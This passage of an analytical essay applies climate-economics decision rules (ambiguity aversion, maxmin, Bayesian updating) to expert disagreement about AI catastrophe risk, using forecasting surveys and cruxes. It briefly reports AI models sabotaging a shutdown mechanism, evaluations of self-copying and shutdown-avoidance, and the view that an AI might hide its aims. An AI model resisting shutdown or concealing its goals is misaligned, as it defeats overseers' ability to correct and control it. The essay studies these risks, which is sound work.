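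Part of this agreement comes from how Berger and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each expert's answers. They set the probability of collapse to zero when there was no further warming, which forces the experts to agree at that point. The assumption is reasonable for a collapse that warming would cause. An AI policy would produce similar agreement only if it stopped the dangerous systems from existing at all, and people who fear secret projects or hostile rivals would doubt that any policy could.

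Berger and colleagues gave the experts equal weights because they had no information with which to rank them. Zickfeld and colleagues had warned against treating their panel like an opinion poll, writing that "the route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting". Berger and colleagues assumed that the damage would be a permanent loss of 20% of GDP, a figure they call speculative. It comes from the average size of past economic disasters, most of which were unrelated to the climate.

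When the economic model DICE left out the possible collapse, the best policy allowed 3,813 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2010 and 2100. Including it reduced these emissions by about 13% for a planner with no aversion to risk or ambiguity. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 and no ambiguity aversion, the reduction was 23%. Ambiguity aversion increased it to 26.6%, and warming by 2100 was then 2.7°C instead of 3.1°C. Most of the extra abatement therefore came from including the catastrophe and from risk aversion.

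Berger and colleagues also invented a set of experts whose curves were parallel, so that abatement left their disagreement unchanged. A planner who averaged the experts' curves would have chosen the same policy for the invented experts as for the real ones. With the invented experts, ambiguity aversion had a noticeable effect only when it was set very high. Berger and colleagues conclude that how disagreement changes with abatement matters much more than the exact form of the planner's ambiguity aversion. We can therefore infer little about AI from the climate result until we know how disagreement about AI changes with policy.

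### When the policy itself is ambiguous

Ambiguity aversion can weaken climate policy too. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang applied the smooth rule to three kinds of ambiguity, one at a time. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, gives the best cut in emissions relative to business as usual:

| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions |
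|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.1% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.8% |

A planner who dislikes ambiguity about costs has a reason to cut emissions less, because cost estimates differ more for a large programme than for a small one. When Liu, Wang and Zhang combined ambiguity about damage with ambiguity about costs, the two effects offset each other. Millner and colleagues had warned about this possibility and expected their own result to hold if costs were less ambiguous than benefits.

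The same distinction applies to whether a policy works. Suppose a safety measure would remove a danger under both models, but the probability of the danger is 20% under one and zero under the other. The measure brings both probabilities to zero, which removes the ambiguity, so a maxmin planner would pay up to 20% of the loss for it. Now suppose the danger is 20% under both models, but the measure would remove it under one and do nothing under the other. Acting then introduces ambiguity, and a maxmin planner would pay nothing because the worst case is still 20%. A planner who averages the models with equal weights would pay up to 10% of the loss in both cases.

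Doubt about whether AI is dangerous and doubt about whether safety measures would work are both common in arguments about AI. The first tends to make ambiguity aversion favour the measures, while the second tends to make it count against them. A planner who knows only that experts disagree about AI risk cannot tell which effect is stronger.

### Two camps that reverse the result

A country is deciding whether to slow its own AI development. One camp is pessimistic about AI and fears that more reckless rivals would take the lead. The other is less worried and expects a slowdown to give safety researchers more time. The table uses invented numbers and includes an agreement that would make the rivals slow down too.

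| | No slowdown | Slowdown by one country | Agreement that binds rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp that fears rivals | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| Less worried camp | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Average | 20% | 19% | 6% |
| Gap between camps | 20 points | 30 points | 4 points |

A slowdown by one country lowers the average risk by one percentage point, so an averager would pay up to 1% of the loss for it. A maxmin planner would reject it even if it were free, because it raises the worst-case risk from 30% to 34%. A planner with moderate ambiguity aversion would also reject it. If the loss is 100, a planner using the exponential φ rejects the free slowdown even at α = 0.02, the mildest setting in the earlier example.

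The climate result holds for the agreement. The more pessimistic camp expects the larger benefit from it, so the agreement brings the two camps' estimates closer together. An averager would pay up to 14% of the loss for the agreement, a planner with α = 0.1 about 18%, and a maxmin planner 22%. Ambiguity aversion favours the agreement but counts against the other kind of slowdown, even though each camp's views about AI and about rivals are the same in both cases.

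Someone could call the maxmin planner reckless, because the less worried camp thinks the slowdown would cut the risk by more than half. A planner using minimax regret would agree and accept the slowdown at any cost up to 1% of the loss. If the slowdown cost nothing, its largest regret would be 4 points, compared with 6 for carrying on. Both planners could describe their choice as precautionary, since the maxmin planner is guarding against the worst outcome and the minimax regret planner against the worst mistake.

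Ambiguity aversion can also favour less caution when one camp is fatalistic. Suppose one camp thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90% whatever the government does, and another thinks a safety policy would reduce it from 10% to 4%. If the two camps are weighted equally, the policy lowers the average from 50% to 47%, so a planner who uses the average would pay up to 3% of the loss for it. A maxmin planner would pay nothing, because the worst case is 90% with or without the policy. With a loss of 100, a planner using the smooth rule would pay at most about 1 at α = 0.02 and almost nothing at α = 0.1.

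The fatalists' view gives the planner no reason to prefer either option, but under maxmin it blocks any policy that costs something. Removing it from the set would raise the maxmin limit from zero to 6% of the loss. But leaving it out because nothing can be done if it is right would mean choosing models by how useful they are for making decisions, and the view might still be correct. Minimax regret avoids the problem without removing any view, because it compares how much each option would improve matters under each model. Its limit here is 3% of the loss.

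### Expert estimates with and without mitigations

These cases show what could happen, but whether real disagreement about AI behaves this way depends on what experts think particular policies would achieve. The closest large study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

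The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophic harm could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it could be far less severe than extinction. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts.

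The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. For weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21% to 12%. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, and Saeri and colleagues found large, statistically significant differences when they compared each expert's two answers. Most of these experts therefore seem to expect mitigations to help, unlike the camp that fears a slowdown. But the scenario assumes that governments and organisations in general make an effort, so the results are weak evidence about a country acting alone.

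The average estimate can fall whether disagreement shrinks or grows. Suppose half the experts give 22% with mitigations and the other half give 2%, which averages 12%. Under business as usual, the same two groups might have given 38% and 5%, or 23% and 20%. Both pairs average 21.5%. In the first case, mitigations narrow the gap from 33 points to 20, so ambiguity aversion would favour them. In the second, they widen it from 3 points to 20, so ambiguity aversion would count against them.

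Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the business-as-usual average. This interval describes how precisely they estimated the average, and individual views vary much more widely. About 120 members of the panel said they had expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of very roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. An analyst would need the same measure of spread for the mitigation scenario to test the climate condition, and should be able to calculate it from the study's public data.

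The charts in MIT's *Severity & Concern* show how ratings for each risk are spread across the five levels under both scenarios, but that spread combines each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. The project's website alone would not show whether a combined 20% chance of catastrophe means that every expert gave 20%, or that one in five was certain of it and the rest ruled it out.

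The risks with the highest probabilities under business as usual also fell the most. This pattern resembles Berger and colleagues' climate condition, but it compares one risk with another, whereas their condition requires the most pessimistic experts to expect the largest fall in a given risk. Saeri and colleagues add that the pattern may partly reflect arithmetic, because a higher probability has more room to fall.

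Even the variance in each scenario would need careful interpretation, because the experts may have had different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short and acknowledge this drawback. In the written comments, one expert listed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release, while another attributed much of the reduction in risk from misaligned AI to slower progress. If one expert imagines strict rules and another mild ones, their estimates with mitigations will differ even if they agree about what each set of rules would do. The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general, since people concerned about AI risk may be more likely to take part.

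### Extreme camps and very large losses

One extreme view can determine policy under maxmin, and the range of published views on AI is about as wide as it could be. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and describes Yann LeCun's estimate as effectively zero.

An estimated 99% chance of catastrophe does not show whether the person who gave it is a fatalist. The remaining 1% is the chance of avoiding catastrophe averaged over all the policies that might be adopted. Someone who thinks a strict policy has a 10% chance of being adopted must believe that the risk would be at least 90% even with that policy. Someone who thinks it has only a 1% chance of being adopted could believe that it would remove the danger completely. Under maxmin, the first person's estimates might justify paying very little for the policy, while the second's might justify paying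 almost as much as the catastrophe would cost.

The smooth rule lets a planner give an extreme camp a small weight, but ambiguity aversion can make that camp's effective weight much larger. With the exponential φ, a camp's effective weight is proportional to its original weight multiplied by e^(αLp), where L is the loss from a catastrophe and p is the probability the camp assigns to one. Suppose fatalists who say 90% get a weight of 1%, and everyone else says 10%. If the loss is 100, the fatalists' effective weight is about 5% at α = 0.02 and 97% at α = 0.1. In the second case, the planner would choose policy almost as if the fatalists were right, despite considering that very unlikely.

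Because α and L appear only as a product, a larger loss has the same effect as stronger ambiguity aversion. If α stays at 0.02 but the loss increases from 100 to 500, the fatalists' effective weight again rises from 5% to 97%. For a loss as large as extinction, the exponential rule can be almost identical to maxmin, even for a planner whose aversion to ambiguity looks mild in everyday decisions.

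Berger and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale. With moderate risk aversion, raising their coefficient for aversion to model uncertainty from 0 to 10 reduced emissions by 1.3% when a collapse of the Atlantic circulation cost 10% of GDP. The reduction was 8.1% when the collapse cost 20% of GDP and 19.8% when it cost 30%, about 15 times the reduction for a 10% loss.

Millner and colleagues used a different φ, under which multiplying every expected utility by the same number leaves the effective weights unchanged. If utility is minus the expected loss, the size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect the weights, but the ratio between the camps' probabilities affects them strongly. At their representative setting, ξ = 10, a camp that puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% gains 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as much weight as one that puts it at 10%. The same setting made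 little difference in DICE with standard damages. Millner and colleagues caution that any calibration of ξ depends on where the utility scale starts, so a value that seems moderate for the climate may be extreme for AI.

Extinction also causes a problem for the utility functions that climate economists use. One common choice is the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This is manageable when a catastrophe destroys 20% of GDP. But if extinction counts as zero consumption, any chance of it gives a policy an expected utility of minus infinity, so a policy with a 1% risk is rated as bad as one with a 90% risk. The planner therefore has to assign extinction a finite value, and under the exponential rule that value affects the camps' weights as strongly as α does.

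A maxmin planner who rejects a policy would still reject it if the catastrophe were worse. The slowdown by one country still raises the worst-case probability of catastrophe from 30% to 34%, and the fatalists still say the safety policy would achieve nothing. The most the averager would give up for a policy, however, grows in proportion to the loss. If a catastrophe were as bad as losing 100 years of world output, the averager would give up as much as three years of output for the safety policy in the fatalist example, and the maxmin planner would still give up nothing.

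### Ambiguity about the benefits of AI

Slowing AI could also mean giving up cures and economic growth, and the camps disagree about how large these benefits would be. This disagreement can favour more caution, whereas ambiguity about the cost of abatement weakens climate policy. If the world without advanced AI would be much like today's, the camps can roughly agree on how good that world would be, so their disagreement about benefits affects only the value of going ahead. An ambiguity-averse planner gives more weight to the camp that expects less from AI, and so has more reason to wait.

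*Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. Some investments are worth making under risk but not under ambiguity, and none are worth making only under ambiguity. Developing advanced AI is an investment with ambiguous returns, but so is a safety programme that may not work, so ambiguity can deter either one. The paper applies this result to green finance, where the investments that ambiguity deters would protect the environment.

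The argument for waiting fails if the world without AI is the more ambiguous option. Suppose AI would remove the danger of catastrophe from all other causes, such as pandemics, but create a 6% danger of its own. One camp puts the danger from other causes at zero and the other at 10%. A planner who averages the two estimates would wait, because the risk without AI is then 5%. A maxmin planner, who compares worst cases, would go ahead, because the worst case is 10% without AI and 6% with it.

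Benefits can also change which camp counts as pessimistic. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may expect both greater dangers and greater rewards than someone who sees it as normal technology. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −100, and the first camp values success at 100 and the second at 10. A safety law would halve the risk according to both:

| | Risk without law | Risk with law | Expected value without law | Expected value with law |
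|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful-AI camp | 20% | 10% | 60 | 80 |
| Normal-technology camp | 2% | 1% | 7.8 | 8.9 |

If the planner ignored AI's benefits, the powerful-AI camp would be the worst case, and a maxmin planner would give up as much as 10 for the law. With the benefits included, the normal-technology camp has the lower expected value, and that limit falls to 1.1. The limit for a planner who averages the camps rises from 5.5 to about 10.6, because preventing a catastrophe now also preserves the benefits. The law widens the gap between the camps' expected values from 52 to 71, even though it narrows the gap between their probabilities of catastrophe from 18 points to 9. A planner who asked the camps only for probabilities would therefore wrongly expect ambiguity aversion to favour the law.

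## How evidence narrows a set of priors

Evidence, like policy, can bring rival estimates closer together. If data showed that one camp was badly wrong about AI, a planner could give its view less weight or remove it from the prior set. The choice between averaging, maxmin and the smooth rule would then matter less. Climate scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity in this way, although it took four decades. AI camps will converge only if they disagree about something observable before a catastrophe.

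### Updating priors and discarding them

One way to use new data is to keep every prior in the set and update each by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, and both then see a result that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their estimates rise to 99% and 53%. A second such result raises them to 99.9% and 92%, so the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 46 and then to 8.

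Evidence narrows the gap between the two scientists because both left room for doubt. It can't change a prior of 0% or 100%, so if people start out certain of different things, their set of priors stays as wide as it began.

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, add a way to discard priors. They use "theory" for a prior together with an account of how the data arise. After each observation, the decision maker works out how probable each theory made all the data so far, and keeps a theory only if

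P(data | theory) ≥ α × P(data | best theory).

The number α is above 0 and at most 1. If it is 1, the decision maker keeps only the theory that explains the data best, and if it is close to 0, they keep nearly all the theories. They then apply Bayes' rule to the theories they kept. Because the test uses the whole record every time, they can restore a discarded theory if it fits later data better.

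Suppose camp A gives an event a probability of 0.9, camp B gives it 0.8, and it happens. A planner who had weighted the camps equally would now weight them 53:47. After five independent events of this kind, the weights would be 64:36, since camp A gave the whole series a probability of 0.59 and camp B gave it 0.33. With α = 0.1, camp B would survive 19 such events and drop out at the 20th. If the 21st event failed to happen, camp B would return, because it had thought a failure twice as likely as camp A had.

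Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a nearly unbroken run of successes. If camp A is right, about one event in ten will not happen, and each failure cancels out about six successes, so a planner would typically need around 80 events to reach weights of 95:5. If both camps had given every event a probability of 0.9, no number of events would shift the weights or remove either camp, however much they disagreed about what would happen later.

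Under the smooth rule, a planner can shift second-order weights gradually. A maxmin planner has no such weights, so a camp that is certain of its view keeps its full influence until it fails the test. If that camp is the most pessimistic, the choice of α determines how long it can dictate policy.

Evidence can also widen the set. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, an urn holds five balls. A coin toss decided whether one of them is black or white. The other four include at least one of each colour, but their mix is otherwise unknown, and a new person replaces all four before every draw. Before any draws, the chance that the coin ball is black is 50%. After one black draw, it could be anywhere from 57% to 67%, because a black ball is stronger evidence if few of the other four were black. After five draws, three of them black, Epstein and Schneider find a range of about 40% to 80% with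 α = 0.1. A long enough series narrows the range again, but the player never learns what the next four balls will be.

In Epstein and Schneider's model, the player would eventually learn the mix if nobody replaced the four balls. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, however, presents a model in which ambiguity can persist even when the urn doesn't change. AI seems closer to the changing urn, because developers replace their systems every few months and nobody is sure which lessons from one generation will hold for the next.

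### Four decades of work on climate sensitivity

In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, relying mainly on two groups' climate models. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, partly because studies of recent warming had pointed to low values. Its 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, where "likely" means a chance of at least two thirds. That range is half as wide as the 1979 one, but the comparison is rough because Charney's panel did not attach a formal probability to its range.

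The narrowing came from combining several kinds of evidence. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and 24 other scientists published an influential review that used three:

- Physical processes. Satellite observations and detailed simulations show how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. Evidence that low clouds amplify warming made the lowest sensitivities hard to defend.
- The temperature record since the 19th century. Very low sensitivities struggle to explain the warming so far. The record is less useful for ruling out high ones, because air pollution has hidden an uncertain amount of warming.
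- Ancient climates. The planet was several degrees colder at the height of the last ice age, when there was less carbon dioxide in the air and more ice to reflect sunlight. If the climate were extremely sensitive, it should have been colder still.

Sherwood and colleagues worked out how probable each kind of evidence would be at each possible climate sensitivity, then multiplied the results. This is Bayes' rule again, and the multiplication depends on the kinds of evidence being close to independent. Combining four equally precise measurements halves the uncertainty of a single one if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they all share the same error.

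Scientists could narrow the range of climate sensitivity because it affects many things they can observe. A sensitivity of 6°C has implications for the ice age, the 20th century and clouds today, and scientists can check these without waiting for carbon dioxide to double. Rival AI camps would need similar implications to check, and one group of researchers has asked them directly what these might be.

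### Eight weeks of discussion about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 20% and 0.12%, used earlier for the worried and sceptical camps, come from an experiment in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

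The concerned group had 11 members, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. They had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptical group had nine "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two experts in the field. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

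Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and met opponents in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
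|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which means they had revised their forecasts of policy.

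Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the gap persisted. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group itself did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, also barely moved either side. Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often report a clear change of mind either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

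Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference may come more from the positions than from the people who hold them, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

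The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

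The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcomes, so the medians alone don't show which mattered more. Another forecast suggests it was mainly the period. When the groups estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so including less complete disasters did not close the gap. If much of the disagreement is about timing, a planner who cares equally about all future generations faces less ambiguity about whether AI will do great harm than one who looks only to 2100. Timing could still greatly affect what each camp thinks a policy would achieve now.

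### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The groups then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each crux, they estimated the probability that the event it asked about would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the risk if it did not.

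The table gives each group's medians for five of these questions, with the concerned group first. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the weights a planner would give the two groups after seeing the event happen, having started at 50:50 and treated each group's medians as one prior.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Planner's weights |
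|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down | 25% and 1% | 25% and 1% | 22.8% and 0.1% | 96:4 |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% and 0.25% | 17% and 1.3% | 23.4% and 0.1% | 95:5 |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% and 10% | 21% and 0.1% | 21% and 0.1% | 89:11 |
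| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI | 5% and 5% | 2% and 0.1% | 23.8% and 0.1% | 50:50 |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% and 20% | 20% and 0.12% | 23.8% and 0.1% | 33:67 |

The event in the top row was the best crux for bringing the groups together. The researchers named it after ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They calculated that learning whether it happened would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The reduction is small because the groups disagree about what the answer would mean. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold but reach only 1%, while the concerned group's would still be 25%.

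Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a much better crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think the risk would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would almost completely agree about the risk. Their disagreement is parametric in the sense used earlier, but the real groups also disagree about the way dangerous abilities would lead to catastrophe.

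A sceptic may also end up raising their estimate of the risk substantially, but probability theory limits how likely they can consistently think this is. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself make their present estimate more than 0.1%.

The 5% figure describes how far the opponents expect to converge, but a planner committed to neither side could learn much more from the same event. If evaluators found the three abilities, a planner who gave the two groups equal weights at first would move to 96:4 in favour of the concerned group, and the weighted average of the two risk estimates would rise from about 12% to 24%. If evaluators found nothing by 2030, the weights would be 43:57 and the average would be about 10%.

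But treating each camp as a single prior can also mislead a planner. If the US made testing mandatory, the weights would move to 89:11, although neither group thought testing would change the risk. A planner should make that shift only if a camp that is right about American regulation is also more likely to be right about AI catastrophe.

The two groups' most important cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research and war between major powers, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. For both groups, however, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would respond if the median superforecaster raised the probability of extinction from AI to at least 5%, and the concerned group would respond if three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates.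 Deferring to well-informed peers is reasonable, but a group's members may then all change their estimates together or not at all, so a planner should not treat those estimates as independent evidence.

### Forecasts of AI progress and what happened

There is plenty of data on what AI systems can do, and forecasters have made many predictions that can now be checked, even though no AI catastrophe has occurred.

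The earlier tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more:

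| Result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

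If these four events were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, enough to move equal weights to 98:2. But they are not independent, because all four reflect unexpectedly fast progress in the same kind of system. If they count as one surprise of average size, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1, and the weights move only to about 74:26.

Even that shift concerns the speed of AI progress, not its danger. Specialists were more worried about AI on average, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected too much of climate technology, and the specialists made the larger errors there. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between individual forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including AI.

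This result has limits too. Many of the 38 questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Such questions may be too easy to show who understands AI best. Most of them are also not about the causes of catastrophe, so a camp could do badly on them and still be right about the danger.

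More recent forecasts have also tended to be too cautious. In October 2026, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

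Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, for example, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The sample is small, but forecasters were most wrong about an ability that could do serious harm.

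### Whether the camps have moved

Fast progress has settled some arguments about timing but not the argument about risk. The question about novel mathematics in the 2023 experiment is an example. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If that counts as the event in question, the sceptics had thought it more likely than the concerned group had, at 20% against 10%. Mechanical updating from equal weights would therefore give the sceptics two thirds of the weight. But neither group had expected the event to change its estimate of the risk much, and the concerned group had expected its estimate to fall slightly.

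Many reports of alarming behaviour would not satisfy the crux about dangerous abilities. It requires METR or a similar organisation to conclude that leading systems can plan effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a test. Published tests from 2025 matched parts of this description. The UK AI Security Institute found that systems could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves, but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Neither result shows that one system has all three abilities in the real world. Systems have improved a great deal since then, and the question does not close until the end of 2030.

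Partial results like these leave each camp free to keep its interpretation. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, when asked about AI that avoids shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system resisting a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless case that meets the definition only on a technicality. Both could read the same report as confirming what they already believed.

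The normal technology view is mainly a claim about slow adoption, and its leading advocates have not tied it to slow progress in capability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. For the same reason, a breakthrough in mathematics does not refute the view.

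Adoption is a better test of their view, and so far the results are mixed. The share of work tasks done with AI help was 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. But Todd reports that AI had no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had predicted. People who fear that AI will escape human control can also accept these results, because they do not think the danger depends on AI first transforming the economy.

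### Evidence about an event that can happen only once

The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence for the sceptics. The concerned group's 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI, while the sceptics' 0.12% implies a 99.88% chance. If humanity reaches 2100 without one, a planner who began with equal weights should move only to 44% for the concerned group and 56% for the sceptics. If the concerned group's risk were spread evenly over the period, survival to the end of 2026 would move the weights by about a quarter of a percentage point.

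Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to begin only when AI surpasses humans by a wide margin. Until then, they are as confident of survival as the sceptics are, so survival until then would not be evidence against their view. Most participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought an existential catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely, so if none happens by then, nearly everyone's forecast will look good.

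A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by more than 160 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to update. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related problem for survivors, the "anthropic shadow". People can only look back on a history in which they survived, so the historical record may make extinction look less likely than it was. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. A planner who accepts the strongest correction would not update on survival at all.

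Smaller disasters could provide evidence for one camp over the other while there is still time to act. The concerned group gave a 5% chance to two AI incidents with large and growing numbers of deaths by 2030, and the sceptics gave 0.25%. If the incidents happened, they would favour the concerned group by 20 to 1. If they did not, a planner who had weighted the two groups equally would shift only to 49:51 in favour of the sceptics. A few years without such incidents should therefore reassure the planner very little.

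The absence of warning signs counts only against camps that expect them. MIRI's researchers think a capable AI might hide its aims until it could no longer be stopped. Someone who holds that view might think a visible warning no more likely than a sceptic would, in which case neither a warning nor its absence would count for or against the view. Others who worry about AI expect a series of worsening accidents, so years without any should count against their view. A planner who puts both groups in one camp would miss this difference.

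Warning signs can change the risk as well as provide evidence about it. In the concerned group's longer forecasts, the median risk was 17% if the escalating incidents happened and 23.4% if they did not. Governments might respond to such incidents with effective safety measures, as some participants thought they had begun to do after GPT-4. But when the group made a ten-minute forecast on a version of the same question, the incidents raised its estimate of the risk to 37%. The group agreed that the incidents were more likely than the sceptics thought, but its forecasts conflicted on whether the incidents would increase or reduce the danger to humanity.

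## Simulated distributions and expert judgments as priors

The concerned forecasters in the 2023 experiment put the risk after a series of deadly AI incidents at 17% in one exercise and 37% in another. By contrast, a climate model run twice with the same code, settings and inputs should give the same result. The decision rules treat both kinds of number as probabilities, so a planner needs to know how people arrive at them.

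### From equations to a density

The most detailed climate models are too slow to run thousands of times, so teams that estimate climate sensitivity often use simpler ones. The simplest treats the planet as a single body that warms until it loses as much heat as it gains:

C × (rate of warming) = F − λT.

Here T is the warming so far, C is the planet's capacity to store heat, F is the extra heating from carbon dioxide and other causes, and λ is the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. When warming stops, T equals F/λ. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so climate sensitivity is 3.9/λ, or 3°C if λ is 1.3.

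To find out which values of λ are plausible, a team works backwards from observations:

1. It chooses a starting density for λ and for the other uncertain settings, such as how much air pollution has cooled the planet.
2. It runs the model with thousands of combinations of settings. Each run produces a simulated temperature history.
3. It works out how probable the observed temperatures would be under each combination, allowing for measurement errors and natural variation.
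4. It multiplies the starting probabilities by these results, as Bayes' rule requires, and adds up over the other settings to leave a density for climate sensitivity alone.

Statisticians also call the starting density a prior. The planner in the study by Millner and colleagues uses the finished density as one of 20 priors.

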